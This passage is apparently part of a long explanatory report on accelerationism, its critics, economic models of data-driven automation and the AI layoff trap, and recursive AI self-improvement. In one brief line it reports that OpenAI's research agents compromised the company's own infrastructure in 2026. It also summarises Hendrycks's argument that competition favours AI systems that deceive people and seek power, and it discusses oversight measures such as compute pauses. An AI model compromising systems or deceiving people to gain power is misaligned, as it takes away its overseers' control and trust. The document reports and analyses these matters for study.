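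Noys also objects to how Land uses the historian Fernand Braudel. Braudel saw markets as local, face to face and controllable, and capitalism as speculative, opaque and monopolistic. Land kept the contrast but gave the market the features Braudel had disliked in capitalism, and celebrated them. Noys finds it telling that Land admired China, where the state directed much of the growth. Shaviro similarly names Reagan, Thatcher and Deng Xiaoping as the people who put acceleration into practice, which implies that the process needed governments to start it.

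Fillip's *Decapitalism, Left Scarcity, and the State* also starts from hidden work, describing labour as "hidden in plain sight" although every economic system would collapse without it. Unlike most of the debate, this claim can be tested. If a port or a warehouse stops within a day when its staff stay at home, people are still running it, whatever its owners say about automation. The claim is much weaker there if the site keeps going for a month.

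The same critics argue that prophecies make choices look inevitable. Compact's *The Dialectic of Dark Enlightenment* calls accelerationism "far too optimistic", because even a prediction of human extinction assumes that history has a goal and will reach it. Left-wing versions are open to the same charge. Gordon (2021) notes in *Left Accelerationism, Transhumanism and the Dialectic* that the writer Aaron Bastani calls his automated communist future both "inevitable and near at hand" and "a politics rather than some inevitable future". These descriptions conflict, because a future that depends on winning a political argument might not happen.

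Land's best reply follows from his view that ownership law misdescribes automated capital, which has owners who do not control it. An owner who refuses to follow the market loses money, and someone who does follow it eventually takes over the business. Naming a company's shareholders therefore does not prove that they could run it differently.

In *The Machine No Longer Needs a Master*, a response to Naomi Klein and Astra Taylor's book *End Times Fascism*, Self (2026) identifies a related danger in looking for culprits. He says Klein and Taylor combine Christian millenarians, nationalist politicians, technology oligarchs, fossil-fuel interests and billionaire survivalists into one political force. He thinks these groups are too different to share a single intention, and that Klein and Taylor have mistaken their picture of the phenomenon for its cause. Critics who treat all owners as if they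 had a single mind make the same mistake they find in Land.

Competition can make an owner's refusal to automate ineffective. Suppose a supermarket chain refuses to install automatic ordering and loses its customers to a rival that has it. The owners had a choice, but it did not change the outcome. If a parliament sets the same limit for every chain in the country, no chain loses customers to a domestic rival that automates more. People who have lost the power to choose as owners can therefore still have it as citizens. Noys is right that laws and governments matter, even though Land is right that individual capitalists may not.

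### Competition without brakes

Critics from AI safety accept that a firm that slows down loses ground, and this alarms them. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, argues that competition among companies and armed forces will favour AI systems that automate human roles, deceive people and gain power. The founders of e/acc had used natural selection to argue for haste, but Hendrycks draws the opposite conclusion because selection favours whatever spreads, even at other people's expense.

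An economy can become careless even if no firm in it changes its practices. Suppose careful and careless firms start with equal amounts of capital. The careful firms pay for testing and human review and grow by 5% a quarter, while the careless ones grow by 10%. After ten years, the careless firms hold about 87% of the capital.

Accelerationists can reply that carelessness also endangers the careless firm. Suppose such a firm has a probability q of losing everything each quarter. Its expected growth factor is then 1.10 × (1 − q), which falls below the careful firms' 1.05 once q exceeds about 4.5%. Above that level, competition would on average reward caution. But this argument holds only if the firm itself bears the loss. Competition does not correct carelessness if the product harms strangers and the firm survives, or if the accident is large enough to destroy the market. Much of the disagreement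 between e/acc and its critics in AI safety is about which kind of accident to expect.

Vitalik Buterin sought a middle position between the two camps. In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, he agreed with Andreessen that technology has done enormous good and that delay has costs, but treated advanced AI as a special danger. He proposed "d/acc", in which the d can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. It means speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as vaccines, air filtration and secure software. Buterin reasons that where defence is easy, small communities can govern themselves without a strong central protector. One of his examples is Switzerland, whose mountains make it hard to conquer and whose cantons have kept much of their power.

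His follow-up, *d/acc: one year later* (2025), added two ways to restrain AI development. The first is legal liability for those who use, deploy or develop AI, which would make a careless firm bear more of the harm it causes. The second, a stronger measure in case liability is not enough, is the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years. Industrial-scale AI chips would keep running only if they received signatures from three international bodies every week. The signatures would authorise all such chips or none, so the bodies could not favour one company over another.

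An e/acc supporter would ask who decides which technologies are defensive. A program that finds software flaws helps both the company that repairs them and the thief who exploits them. If most users take ten days to install a repair and attackers need only three to exploit the flaw, attackers have seven days to strike, and a better program gives them more flaws to use. The same program becomes defensive if users install repairs overnight. Buterin's categories therefore depend on how quickly institutions react as well as on the technology, and a planner who used them would often have to reclassify inventions.

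D/acc also has a tension that Buterin can reduce but not remove. He wants to spread power among many people because he fears a single ruler, but the more independent developers there are, the harder it is for any of them to slow down without losing ground to the rest. His computing pause addresses this by letting a few institutions switch off everyone's hardware, which is the kind of concentrated power that e/acc warns about. Requiring signatures from three bodies makes abuse harder, but it also gives each body a veto over most of the world's AI.

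### Is the runaway process real?

Noys and Hendrycks disagree about whether capitalism is accelerating. In *Malign Velocities*, Noys described the acceleration that Land celebrated in the 1990s as largely illusory. The technology bubble burst in March 2000 and the financial system failed in 2008. Land had missed, in Noys's words, "the future of crash and crisis". If Noys is right, capitalism keeps stalling and needs governments to restart it, so it is unlikely to run out of control. Hendrycks fears that it is very likely to. Evidence of stagnation supports Noys and weakens the safety critics' warning, while evidence that machines are taking over work at an increasing rate does the opposite.

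Their remedies also differ. If the problem is who owns the technology, a pause in AI development leaves the same people in charge when it ends. Changing the owners may achieve little if the problem is competition, because a workers' cooperative competing with automated firms still has to match their prices, and a socialist state in an arms race still has reason to automate its weapons.

Noys and Hendrycks disagree less than they seem to. Noys attributes the experience of acceleration to capitalism's real drive to accumulate and to squeeze labour. Hendrycks describes pressures on companies and armed forces, and his argument does not require capital to have a will. Neither believes in the destiny that Land describes. Spike Art Magazine takes a position between them, arguing that "runaway forces of techno-capital" are already subjugating people, though by slow erosion and without a singularity.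 Its examples include declining human intellect, which might result from the technology itself, and a lack of protection for workers, which is a political failure.

Researchers could learn more from an industry where competition suddenly weakened, for instance because a government shut out foreign rivals. If firms there automated more slowly after that, it would support the critics who blame competition. If they automated just as fast, to save on wages or weaken a union, the owners' interests would be the better explanation, and agreements among competitors to slow down would not address the main cause.

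## How does automation feed on the data it produces?

Noys and Hendrycks disagree about whether the economy contains a runaway process, and neither describes one precisely enough to calculate where it would lead. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) describes a single feedback loop precisely enough to do so. Work produces data, the data make machines better at the work, and firms then give more of the work to machines, which produce more data as they do it.

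In a call centre, for example, staff answer customers and the company keeps the transcripts. It trains software on them until the software can handle simple complaints more cheaply than a person can. The calls the software handles produce new transcripts, and so do the harder calls that still go to the staff.

### The model

Farboodi and colleagues treat the economy as a long list of tasks, each of which can be done by either people or capital, meaning machines and the computers behind them. People are equally productive at every task and never improve. A machine's productivity at a task is f × D^η, where D is the data the task has generated so far and f is how much machines gain from such data. Each unit of work adds a unit of data, whoever does it, and data never go out of date. Firms use whichever is cheaper, people or machines. Labour therefore "trains its own replacement", because workers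 whose task is still too expensive to automate produce the data that will make it cheaper to automate.

The exponent η (eta) measures the returns to data. It lies between 0 and 1, so each extra unit of data helps less than the one before. To become twice as productive, a machine needs 4 times as much data if η is 0.5, and 32 times as much if η is 0.2.

The other parameter, σ (sigma), measures how easily tasks substitute for each other. If one task becomes 1% more expensive relative to another, the economy uses about σ% less of it relative to the other. σ is low for the work of a surgeon and an anaesthetist, because an operation needs both, and high for two ways of delivering the same parcel.

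The central result is that machines eventually do almost every task if σ ≤ 1/η. If σ > 1/η, people keep some tasks forever, provided that machines gain much more from data in some tasks than in others. Both results assume that capital and labour are fixed and that data from one task are useless for any other.

When η is 0.5, the threshold for σ is 2. Suppose machines already do two tasks, A and B, that are alike except that A has four times as much data. Machines are then twice as productive at A.

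- If σ is 1.5, firms use 1.41 times as much capital on A as on B, and A's output is 2 × 1.41, or 2.83, times B's. New data arrive in the ratio 2.83 to 1, while the existing stocks are in the ratio 4 to 1, so B gradually catches up.
- If σ is 3, firms use four times as much capital on A, and A's output is eight times B's. New data arrive in the ratio 8 to 1, and B falls further behind.

In general, the ratio of new data between two tasks equals the ratio of their existing data raised to the power ση, so the data gap between them closes when ση is below 1. When the gap widens, capital earns so much in the data-rich tasks that it becomes too expensive to use elsewhere, and firms may even return some automated tasks to people.

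### Wages and the last tasks

More productive machines raise the value of the work that people still do, but automation also crowds people into fewer tasks, which lowers their wages. Farboodi and colleagues find that when σ ≤ 1/η, these effects eventually cancel exactly, so wages rise for a while and then level off. If people keep some tasks forever, the crowding ends and wages grow without limit. Workers do worse in the long run when tasks depend closely on each other, because the economy then needs more of the tasks that machines are bad at, and doing those tasks generates the data that machines lacked.

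Capital's share of income approaches 100% in both cases. Even if wages grew without limit, workers' share of output would fall toward zero. The model has no unemployment, so it predicts stagnant pay rather than mass layoffs in a fully automated economy.

The last tasks take a long time to automate. Machines could do them, but people would be cheaper. When σ is below 1/η and capital is fixed, people's share of tasks eventually falls in proportion to t^(−η/(1−η)), where t is time. If η is 0.5, the share falls in proportion to 1/t, so if people did 10% of tasks after 20 years, they would do 5% after 40 and 1% after 200. If η is 0.2, each halving of their share would take 15 times as long as the process had already lasted.

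This pattern, called a power law, describes the end of the process, but the beginning can be fast. In one of the paper's simulations, the slowdown came when machines already did about 95% of tasks. Governments trying to respond in time would care mostly about the period before the slowdown, and the power law sets no minimum length for that period.

### Data that help with other tasks

Training on emails may also make a model better at writing advertisements, though probably not at driving a car. Farboodi and colleagues call such effects spillovers. Suppose every task benefits from the data of every other, directly or through a chain of intermediate tasks, and these chains have a maximum length and a minimum strength. Then machines eventually do practically everything, whatever the values of σ and η.

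The case in which people keep some tasks therefore depends on AI being unable to carry what it learns from one kind of work to another. How well AI does this is an open empirical question. The paper cites evidence that training a model on one task helps it with others of the same kind, but results for different kinds are mixed. In the simulations, these spillovers raised the level of automation but did not change its long-run speed.

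Spillovers can also be uneven. Farboodi and colleagues consider a "core" of closely linked sectors, such as software, and a "periphery" that gains little from the core's data. Firms automate the core first. Its data make machines still more productive there, which draws capital away from everything else. Peripheral firms automate only once machines are productive enough at their tasks, and this threshold rises with core productivity raised to the power (σ − 1)/σ. If σ is 2, a fourfold increase in core productivity doubles the threshold. When σ is above 1, stronger links within the core can thus delay automation in the periphery, and observers there might mistake the delay for a permanent limit.

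### Inefficiency and explosive growth

Firms in the model share their data for free, so none of them considers how much its data will help others later. Farboodi and colleagues prove that the market therefore almost always misallocates capital in an economy with two groups of tasks, no labour and no spillovers, where machines benefit equally from data in both groups. The market allocates capital efficiently only if σ equals 1/η. A planner maximising output over time would initially move capital towards the tasks with less data if σ were below that value, and towards those with more data if it were above.

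The paper suggests that the market is "inefficient" because it automates too slowly, not too much. In a simulation with labour put back in and σ below 1/η, the planner automated faster than the market did. The paper measures efficiency by total output, which doesn't account for who receives the income or for the customers firms lose when other firms lay off staff.

If households can save and invest in more capital, output in the model becomes infinite in a finite time, even if η is small and capital wears out quickly. More capital produces more output, which generates more data, which makes each machine more productive. Suppose an economy invests 20% of its output and loses 5% of its capital to wear each year. If a unit of capital produces 0.5 units of output a year, the capital stock grows by 5%. If better data raise that to 1 unit, it grows by 15%. Land's explosion requires this kind of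 rising yield, but he gave no figures for it.

The proof assumes that all tasks are identical and that there are no spillovers, though Farboodi and colleagues expect explosive growth even if tasks differ. Neither data nor capital alone could produce such growth. In practice some limit would stop it, but the model does not include limits on energy, raw materials or land.

The model by Farboodi and colleagues also sets no upper limit on how far data can raise productivity. It starts from the finding that AI models' errors fall as a power of the amount of training data, and adds what they admit is a "substantial" assumption, that productivity is the inverse of error. This implies that productivity grows without limit as errors approach zero, which would not happen in a call centre, for example. They reply that firms care about the cost of each task, which would keep falling as computers became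 more plentiful. The model also leaves out new kinds of work. People would have an advantage at each new task until enough data had accumulated, because they learn from fewer examples than machines do.

The model shows how an economy could automate almost everything without anyone planning it, but it includes no loss of human control and does not cover whether people could reverse the automation. Households own the capital and decide how much to save, firms choose the cheaper way to do each task, and the machines have no goals. There is no government or supervisor whose power could weaken. The modeled economy also differs from the self-measuring economy that Land described, because its data record how to do a task, not what capital is worth.

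Better data has contributed to recent progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small language models with different combinations of training methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better datasets cut the computation needed for a given performance 12-fold, while better models cut it 3.7-fold. But the gains from data came from collecting and filtering public text more skilfully. The results support the claim that better data leads to better machines, but provide little evidence on whether automated work generates the data for the next round.

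### The loop inside AI research

AI companies have a version of this loop in which a model helps researchers find better training methods, which they then use to build a better model. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement once AI does most of the work. New algorithms can drive this loop, as well as new data.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that by mid-August, AI agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the company's research organisation. Before June, the agents had run for fewer total hours than the humans worked. But in the previous six months, people had intervened in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote, and people still chose the research priorities.

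A follow-up in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), looked at what the agents could do without help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives its estimates:

| Work | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Tasks that take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. With a 46% success rate per task, agents would complete a five-task project unaided about 2% of the time, assuming success at one task does not affect the others. In March, the figure would have been 0.06%.

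Such help could matter a great deal. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in AI capabilities to better algorithms (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Companies need chips and power stations to build larger models, but a better algorithm can run on the computers they already have. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish expects that progress could speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs grow little.

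"We must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight," Kaplan writes. He published the trend in Anthropic's pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, because companies might use it to agree on limits. One weakness of this measure is that it doesn't cover the later stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems.

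### Will the loop sustain itself?

Whether AI research would accelerate depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains a common test that divides the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort to get a ratio, r. An AI that did all the research would improve faster and faster if r is above 1, but progress would fade if r is below 1.

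Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of computers, so that an AI twice as efficient does twice as much research, and suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. If r is 2, the next two doublings take about 8.5 and 6 months, and the whole infinite series of doublings takes less than 41 months. If r is 0.5, the next two doublings take 24 and 48 months.

The exponent r plays the same role here as η does in the model of Farboodi and colleagues. With capital fixed, a task's data in their model grow at a rate proportional to D^η, while research in this example grows at a rate proportional to its accumulated total raised to the power r. They assume that η is below 1, so data alone cannot cause an explosion in their model, but nobody knows whether r is also below 1.

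The technology writer Ramez Naam estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He argues that each improvement takes more resources than the last, and that AI companies may need better AI to maintain even their current pace. He adds that forecasters have often underestimated AI and that he could be wrong too.

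Outside measurements of AI progress are hard to reconcile. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into an index of AI capabilities, and the best score has risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. That fits Naam's view, though steady growth on an index need not mean steady progress in what AI can accomplish. In November, after Naam wrote, AP (2026) reported an independent finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier.

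The finding came from METR, an evaluation organisation with unusual access to the company. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to interpret it. A company could also work twice as fast and still progress at a steady rate if the problems became twice as hard, which is roughly what Naam suggests.

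Even a careful estimate of r might be too high. Some algorithms save little computation in small models and much more in large ones, so part of their measured benefit comes from growth in computing power, which would be minimal in an explosion driven by software alone. Davidson thinks this bias is small, because companies probably compare each model with one from not long before. In his hypothetical example, a new set of algorithms looks 3.3 times as efficient when trained with more computing power, and 2.5 times as efficient without it. Growth rates depend on the logarithms of these numbers, so the correction lowers r by about a quarter, for example from 1.2 to 0.9. If r is near the threshold, even a modest bias could therefore determine whether it is above or below it.

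### Bottlenecks

The slowest essential part of a research project limits how fast the whole project can go. Suppose a researcher spends half their time coding. If AI makes coding ten times as fast, the researcher finishes 1.8 times as many projects. Even if coding were instant, they would finish only twice as many. Kwa, a researcher at METR, has used this kind of reasoning to argue that faster coding gives limited gains at Anthropic, though he notes that some of his colleagues disagree. OpenAI likewise expects its researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate.

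In the earlier model, these tasks have a low σ. A low σ draws machines towards the tasks that hold everything else back until those tasks have enough data too, so it does not stop automation. These bottlenecks would therefore delay the loop without ending it, unless some essential task, such as judging which questions are worth asking, produces no data that machines can learn from.

Computing power is another kind of bottleneck, since researchers need it to test their ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labour includes the work of AI. Under this formula, doubling the rate of progress takes 3.5 times as much labour if compute is fixed, but only twice as much if compute also doubles.

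METR attributed 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. Tadepalli argues that companies have a strong incentive to buy more computing power for researchers who become more productive, and that accounting for this brings AI's share below 50%. This weakens the case for an explosion on fixed hardware. It is weaker evidence against a larger loop in which better AI leads companies to buy more computers, much as saving and data reinforce each other in the model of Farboodi and colleagues. Tadepalli concludes that regulators who want to slow AI research should restrict the computing power available for it.

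OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 suggests that such restrictions can work but would have to be broad. After its agents compromised its own research infrastructure, the company paused reinforcement learning training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In August it put further security restrictions on a model called Astra. Over the following week, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59% in the training that OpenAI tracked, but researchers shifted to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop.

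## Why would firms keep automating past the point that serves them?

The model of Farboodi and colleagues leaves out one cost of automation. Workers are also customers, so a firm that replaces its staff with software takes income away from people whose spending went mostly to other firms. Economists call the lost sales a demand externality because the firm that causes them bears only a small part of the loss.

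In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) find that when this effect is strong, competing firms automate more than is good for their own profits, even if all of them can see what is happening.

### The layoff trap

Suppose N identical firms sell the same product. Each task is one job, which a person does for a wage w or AI does at a cost c, so automating a task saves s = w − c. Firms must also pay to integrate AI into the business, and they start with the easiest tasks. Once a firm has automated a share α of its tasks, integrating the next one costs kα.

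A laid-off worker recovers a share η of the lost wage, through a new job or through benefits. (This η has nothing to do with the returns to data that Farboodi and colleagues denote by the same letter.) Workers spend a share λ of their income on the industry's product. Each automated task therefore reduces the industry's sales by

ℓ = λ(1 − η)w.

The firms divide the sales equally, so the firm that automates the task loses only ℓ/N and its rivals lose the rest. It keeps automating until the cost of integrating one more task equals the saving minus its own lost sales, or kα = s − ℓ/N. A manager in charge of all N firms would count the whole loss and stop at kα = s − ℓ. This gives two different shares of automated tasks:

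- Each firm on its own chooses (s − ℓ/N)/k.
- All the firms together would earn most at (s − ℓ)/k.

The gap between the share of tasks each firm automates and the share that would be best for all the firms together is ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas give an example in which AI costs 30% of the wage, λ is 0.5 and η is 0.3. If the wage is 1, s is 0.7 and ℓ is 0.5 × 0.7, or 0.35. With five firms and k equal to the wage, each firm automates 0.7 − 0.35/5, or 63% of its tasks. The best share for the five together is 0.7 − 0.35, or 35%.

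In one example, a firm has automated half its tasks. Automating the next one saves 0.7, costs 0.5 to integrate and loses the firm 0.07 in sales, so the firm gains 0.13. Its four rivals lose 0.28 between them. The firm has no reason to stop, even though the industry is 0.15 worse off.

Workers' total income falls by 24.5% if firms stop at automating 35% of tasks, and by 44% if they go on to 63%. Owners also earn less at 63% than at 35%, though in this example each firm still earns slightly more than it would if nobody had automated anything. If laid-off workers find no new income at all, ℓ is 0.5, firms automate 60% of tasks, and each ends up with less profit than it had before AI arrived.

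### Why foresight does not help

The table gives one firm's profit per original job, as a percentage of the wage, compared with a world in which nobody automates.

| This firm automates | Its four rivals automate 35% | Its four rivals automate 63% |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | +6.1 | −1.7 |
| 63% | +10.0 | +2.2 |

The firm earns more by automating 63%, whatever its rivals do. Every firm can reason this way and foresee the result, yet none can do better by holding back alone. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Like the two Amazon booksellers, the firms control their own decisions but not the outcome they produce together.

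An agreement to stop at automating 35% of tasks would raise each firm's profit from 2.2 to 6.1, but a firm that secretly broke it would earn 10.0. Rivals would struggle to detect the breach, because automation happens inside a company, and they could not undo it by retaliating later. A partial agreement would achieve less. If four of the five firms coordinated, they would automate 42% of their tasks, while the fifth would continue to automate 63%.

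### More competition and better AI

Under the same assumptions, a monopolist would automate 35% of tasks, two competing firms 52.5%, five firms 63% and twenty firms 68%. Automation rises with competition because each firm bears a smaller share of the damage. Most of the increase comes with the second firm, so adding or merging a few firms changes little in an industry that already has several.

A λ of 0.5 makes sense only if the "industry" covers much of the economy, since nobody spends half their income on software or haircuts. Such an industry would contain thousands or millions of firms, each of which would ignore nearly all of the loss. In a narrow industry, λ would be small and most of the lost sales would fall on companies in other industries, so even a monopolist would ignore those losses.

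Better AI widens the gap if it produces more per task, but not if it is only cheaper. A cheaper AI raises the saving s, which raises both shares equally. An AI that produces more per task is worse for the firms because each also automates in the hope of taking customers from its rivals. If AI produces 10% more than a person and a unit of output sells for one wage, each firm automates about 70% of its tasks. The best share for all of them remains 35%, because every firm tries to win customers and their efforts cancel out.

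Making AI easier to integrate, which lowers k, first widens the gap and then closes it. If k falls from 1 to 0.7, firms automate 90% when 50% would be best for them collectively, so the gap grows from 28 to 40 percentage points. If k falls to 0.35, the gap disappears because full automation is now the most profitable choice for the firms as a group. By then workers have lost 70% of their income, so a society could escape the layoff trap and still have the loss of income that most people worry about.

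### Taxes and transfers

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas judge policies by whether they change how much firms automate. A tax on capital income fails this test. If the government takes 30% of profits, a firm keeps 70% of whatever it earns, so the number of layoffs that maximized its profit before the tax still does after it.

A universal basic income also fails. It pays everyone the same amount, whether or not they have lost a job, so it adds a fixed sum to the industry's sales that no firm can change by automating. It could widen the gap slightly, because higher sales attract new firms. Payments that go only to people who lose their jobs, however, raise η and so reduce ℓ.

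This is a narrow test, though. A generous basic income could maintain people's living standards and spending while firms automated just as much as before. Maintaining living standards matters more to anyone afraid that mass layoffs would impoverish people than whether firms automate 63% of tasks or 35%.

The policy that closes the gap is a tax on each automated task, equal to the loss it imposes on other firms. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who proposed charging people for the harm they do to others. The right rate is ℓ(1 − 1/N), which is 0.28 of a wage in the example. The tax reduces the firm's gain from automating from 0.63 to 0.35 of a wage, so the firm stops after automating 35% of its tasks.

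Retraining paid for by the tax could eventually make most of the tax unnecessary. If η rose from 0.3 to 0.6, the right tax rate would drop to 0.16 of a wage and the best share of automation would rise to 50%. At an η of 1, no tax would be needed. If η were above 1, meaning that laid-off workers moved to better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little and the government should subsidise automation.

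Firms would still have reason to fight the tax. They gain if the government returns the revenue to them in equal lump sums, but if it spends the money on workers instead, and η has not yet risen, each firm's profit falls from +2.2 to −3.7 on the table's scale. The tax authority would also have to count automated tasks. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think it could do this approximately with payroll records, purchasing records and audits. They also warn that if only one country taxed automation, the automation might move abroad, and they suggest border charges like those some countries consider for carbon.

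A bigger difficulty is that in Farboodi and colleagues' model, the market can automate too slowly because firms ignore how much their data will help others. An economy could contain both effects, and neither model shows which is larger, so we can't tell from theory alone whether automation should be taxed or subsidized.

### Where the money goes

The basic model assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's product. If they spent half, firms would automate 58% of tasks instead of 63%, and if they spent 80%, about 51%. The gap would close only if owners spent everything. Giving workers shares in the company has a similar effect. If firms gave all their profits to workers, who spend half their income in the industry, they would again automate 58% of tasks. No firm would do this voluntarily, because each dollar it shared would bring back only 10 cents in sales.

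Money that owners don't spend on products still goes somewhere. The economist Albrecht (2026) makes this objection in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, a response to a Citrini Research scenario in which AI layoffs cause a financial crisis by 2028. The objection also applies to Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's layoff model, which came out a few days later. Every dollar of output is somebody's income, and capital owners' savings finance investment, such as the hundreds of billions of dollars that technology companies are spending on data centres. In the layoff model, the money that firms pay for AI and its integration leaves the industry, but in reality it pays engineers, electricians and chip makers.

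The accounting is correct but doesn't rule out a slump, because output equals income at every level of output, including a low one. Whether owners' savings become investment depends on whether companies expect to sell what the new equipment produces.

Albrecht also rejects the idea of a spiral with no brake: "There is a natural brake. It's called prices." In the layoff model, prices do fall until customers can afford everything firms make. This doesn't restrain automation, because each firm faces the lower price however many people it employs. But it does make the result less alarming than talk of collapsing demand suggests, since output never falls and a worker who keeps the same wage can buy more with it.

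The layoff model also doesn't produce the spiral in the scenario that Albrecht criticises, where weaker sales push firms into further layoffs, which weaken sales again. In the model, a firm's best choice doesn't depend on how much it sells, so a fall in sales gives it no reason to automate more. Firms overshoot once and stop at 63%. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect layoffs to reinforce each other across industries, but they modelled only one industry and one period.

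The model also understates what automation can do for people. In its basic version, AI produces exactly as much as the workers it replaces, and a planner who gave workers' income half as much weight as profits would allow no automation. Few people would want that policy in an economy where machines made food or medicine more plentiful. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their welfare measure, which counts money, misses some of the gains from more productive AI.

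### New jobs and lower wages

If laid-off workers quickly found jobs at 90% of their old pay, firms would automate 69% of tasks, close to the best share of 65%, so the layoff trap would hardly matter. Albrecht expects people to keep finding work because of comparative advantage. Suppose AI is 100 times as good as a person at coding and 10 times as good at caring for patients. To do the care work a person does in an hour, the AI gives up coding that would take a person 10 hours. The person gives up only one hour of coding, so it makes sense to leave the care to people. Albrecht adds that the number of bank tellers rose after cash machines arrived, because branches became cheaper and banks opened more of them.

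Comparative advantage guarantees that people can do something useful but not that the work will pay well, and Albrecht accepts that wages may fall. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point out that workers who lost their jobs in the past suffered large and lasting losses of earnings, which implies an η below 1. In the McKinsey report *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that the US economy could create more jobs in the next decade than automation replaces, and that the growing occupations could pay more on average. But about 11 million workers may have to change occupation, and only one in seven could do so with little or no retraining. The speed of these moves matters as much to the layoff trap as the final number of jobs.

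If automation lowers wages, people become cheaper relative to machines and firms automate less, which is a negative feedback loop. If wages fell by 20% and nothing else changed, firms would automate 44% of tasks instead of 63%. The share that would serve firms best would also fall, to 22%, because each layoff would save less. Firms would stop automating altogether only if wages fell by about two thirds, almost to the cost of the AI. Workers would then keep their jobs but lose most of their pay, which would also reduce spending.

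Some evidence suggests that wages are adjusting. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026), of the investment firm Apollo, compared occupations that use AI heavily with those that use it less, from 2015 to 2025. After 2023, they found a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in the heavily exposed occupations and no detectable effect on employment. The decline was largest among low earners, especially service workers, and there was no significant effect among top earners. They estimated that 5.8 million workers lost at least $28 billion a year in income, or about $4,800 each. Low earners tend to spend most of their income, so lower wage growth could reduce demand even without layoffs.

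### Slump or boom

Governments and central banks can replace lost spending, but the layoff model has no central bank. The model in Fornaro and Wolf's *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (2026) includes one. In it, owners save a much larger share of their income than workers do, wages adjust slowly, and AI raises the share of tasks that machines perform from 40% to 43%. This increase could eventually raise the economy's output by 10%.

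If the central bank leaves the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) unchanged, output falls by about 7% in the long run. Workers' share of output also falls, from 60% to 57%, so their income drops by about 12%. New machines make investment more attractive, but expected weak sales make it less attractive. In this case the two effects cancel exactly, so investment does not rise to absorb the owners' extra savings, contrary to what Albrecht expects.

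If the central bank instead sets interest rates to keep everyone employed, output rises by the full 10%. Workers' income falls at first, because their share of total income shrinks before the new machines have added much output. In the long run, it is about 4.5% higher than before AI. The same technology can therefore cause a slump or a boom, depending on how the central bank sets rates.

Fornaro and Wolf identify two limits on what a central bank can do. Automation reduces the demand for labour, so full employment may require lower real wages. Since employers rarely cut pay in money terms, prices have to rise instead, and the central bank must tolerate some inflation. Later, weak spending by workers may require an interest rate below zero, which a central bank can't easily set. The model assumes that the central bank knows in advance how fast automation will proceed, so it never reacts too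 late. A real central bank would have to infer the pace from employment and price figures that become available only afterward.

They therefore recommend employment subsidies or cuts in taxes on labour, which make people cheaper to hire and also support workers' spending. In the layoff model, a subsidy of 28% of a wage for each task a person performs would have the same effect on firms' choices as the automation tax. Governments can count employees more easily than automated tasks, but they would have to fund the subsidy, whereas the tax would raise revenue. Fornaro and Wolf call their numbers highly speculative and say they are not predicting a slump.

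Even economists who take a collapse in demand seriously tend to think it unlikely. Imas, who teaches at the University of Chicago and directs research on the economics of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, describes in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* how one could happen. Income moves from workers who would spend it to owners who already have all they want, and the economy contracts. Lichtenberg (2026) writes in Fortune that Imas "didn't arrive at optimism easily", but by June Imas was discussing with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel why such a collapse is improbable. The contraction requires owners who neither consume nor invest and a government that does nothing about it.

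### Jobs and profits in 2026

The layoff trap theory predicts that profits can fall across an industry while its firms replace workers with AI, which could distinguish it from other theories. Technology that cuts costs normally raises profits, at least for a while, so such a fall would be hard to explain without lost demand. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking at customer support, software services and the back offices of banks. They accept that layoffs have not yet reached the necessary scale, and say they have identified a vulnerability, not diagnosed a crisis.

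Technology companies laid off more than 100,000 people in 2025 and attributed over half of those layoffs partly to AI. In February 2026, the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff. A firm that wants to cut staff anyway may blame AI because it makes the firm look better, so broader figures are more useful.

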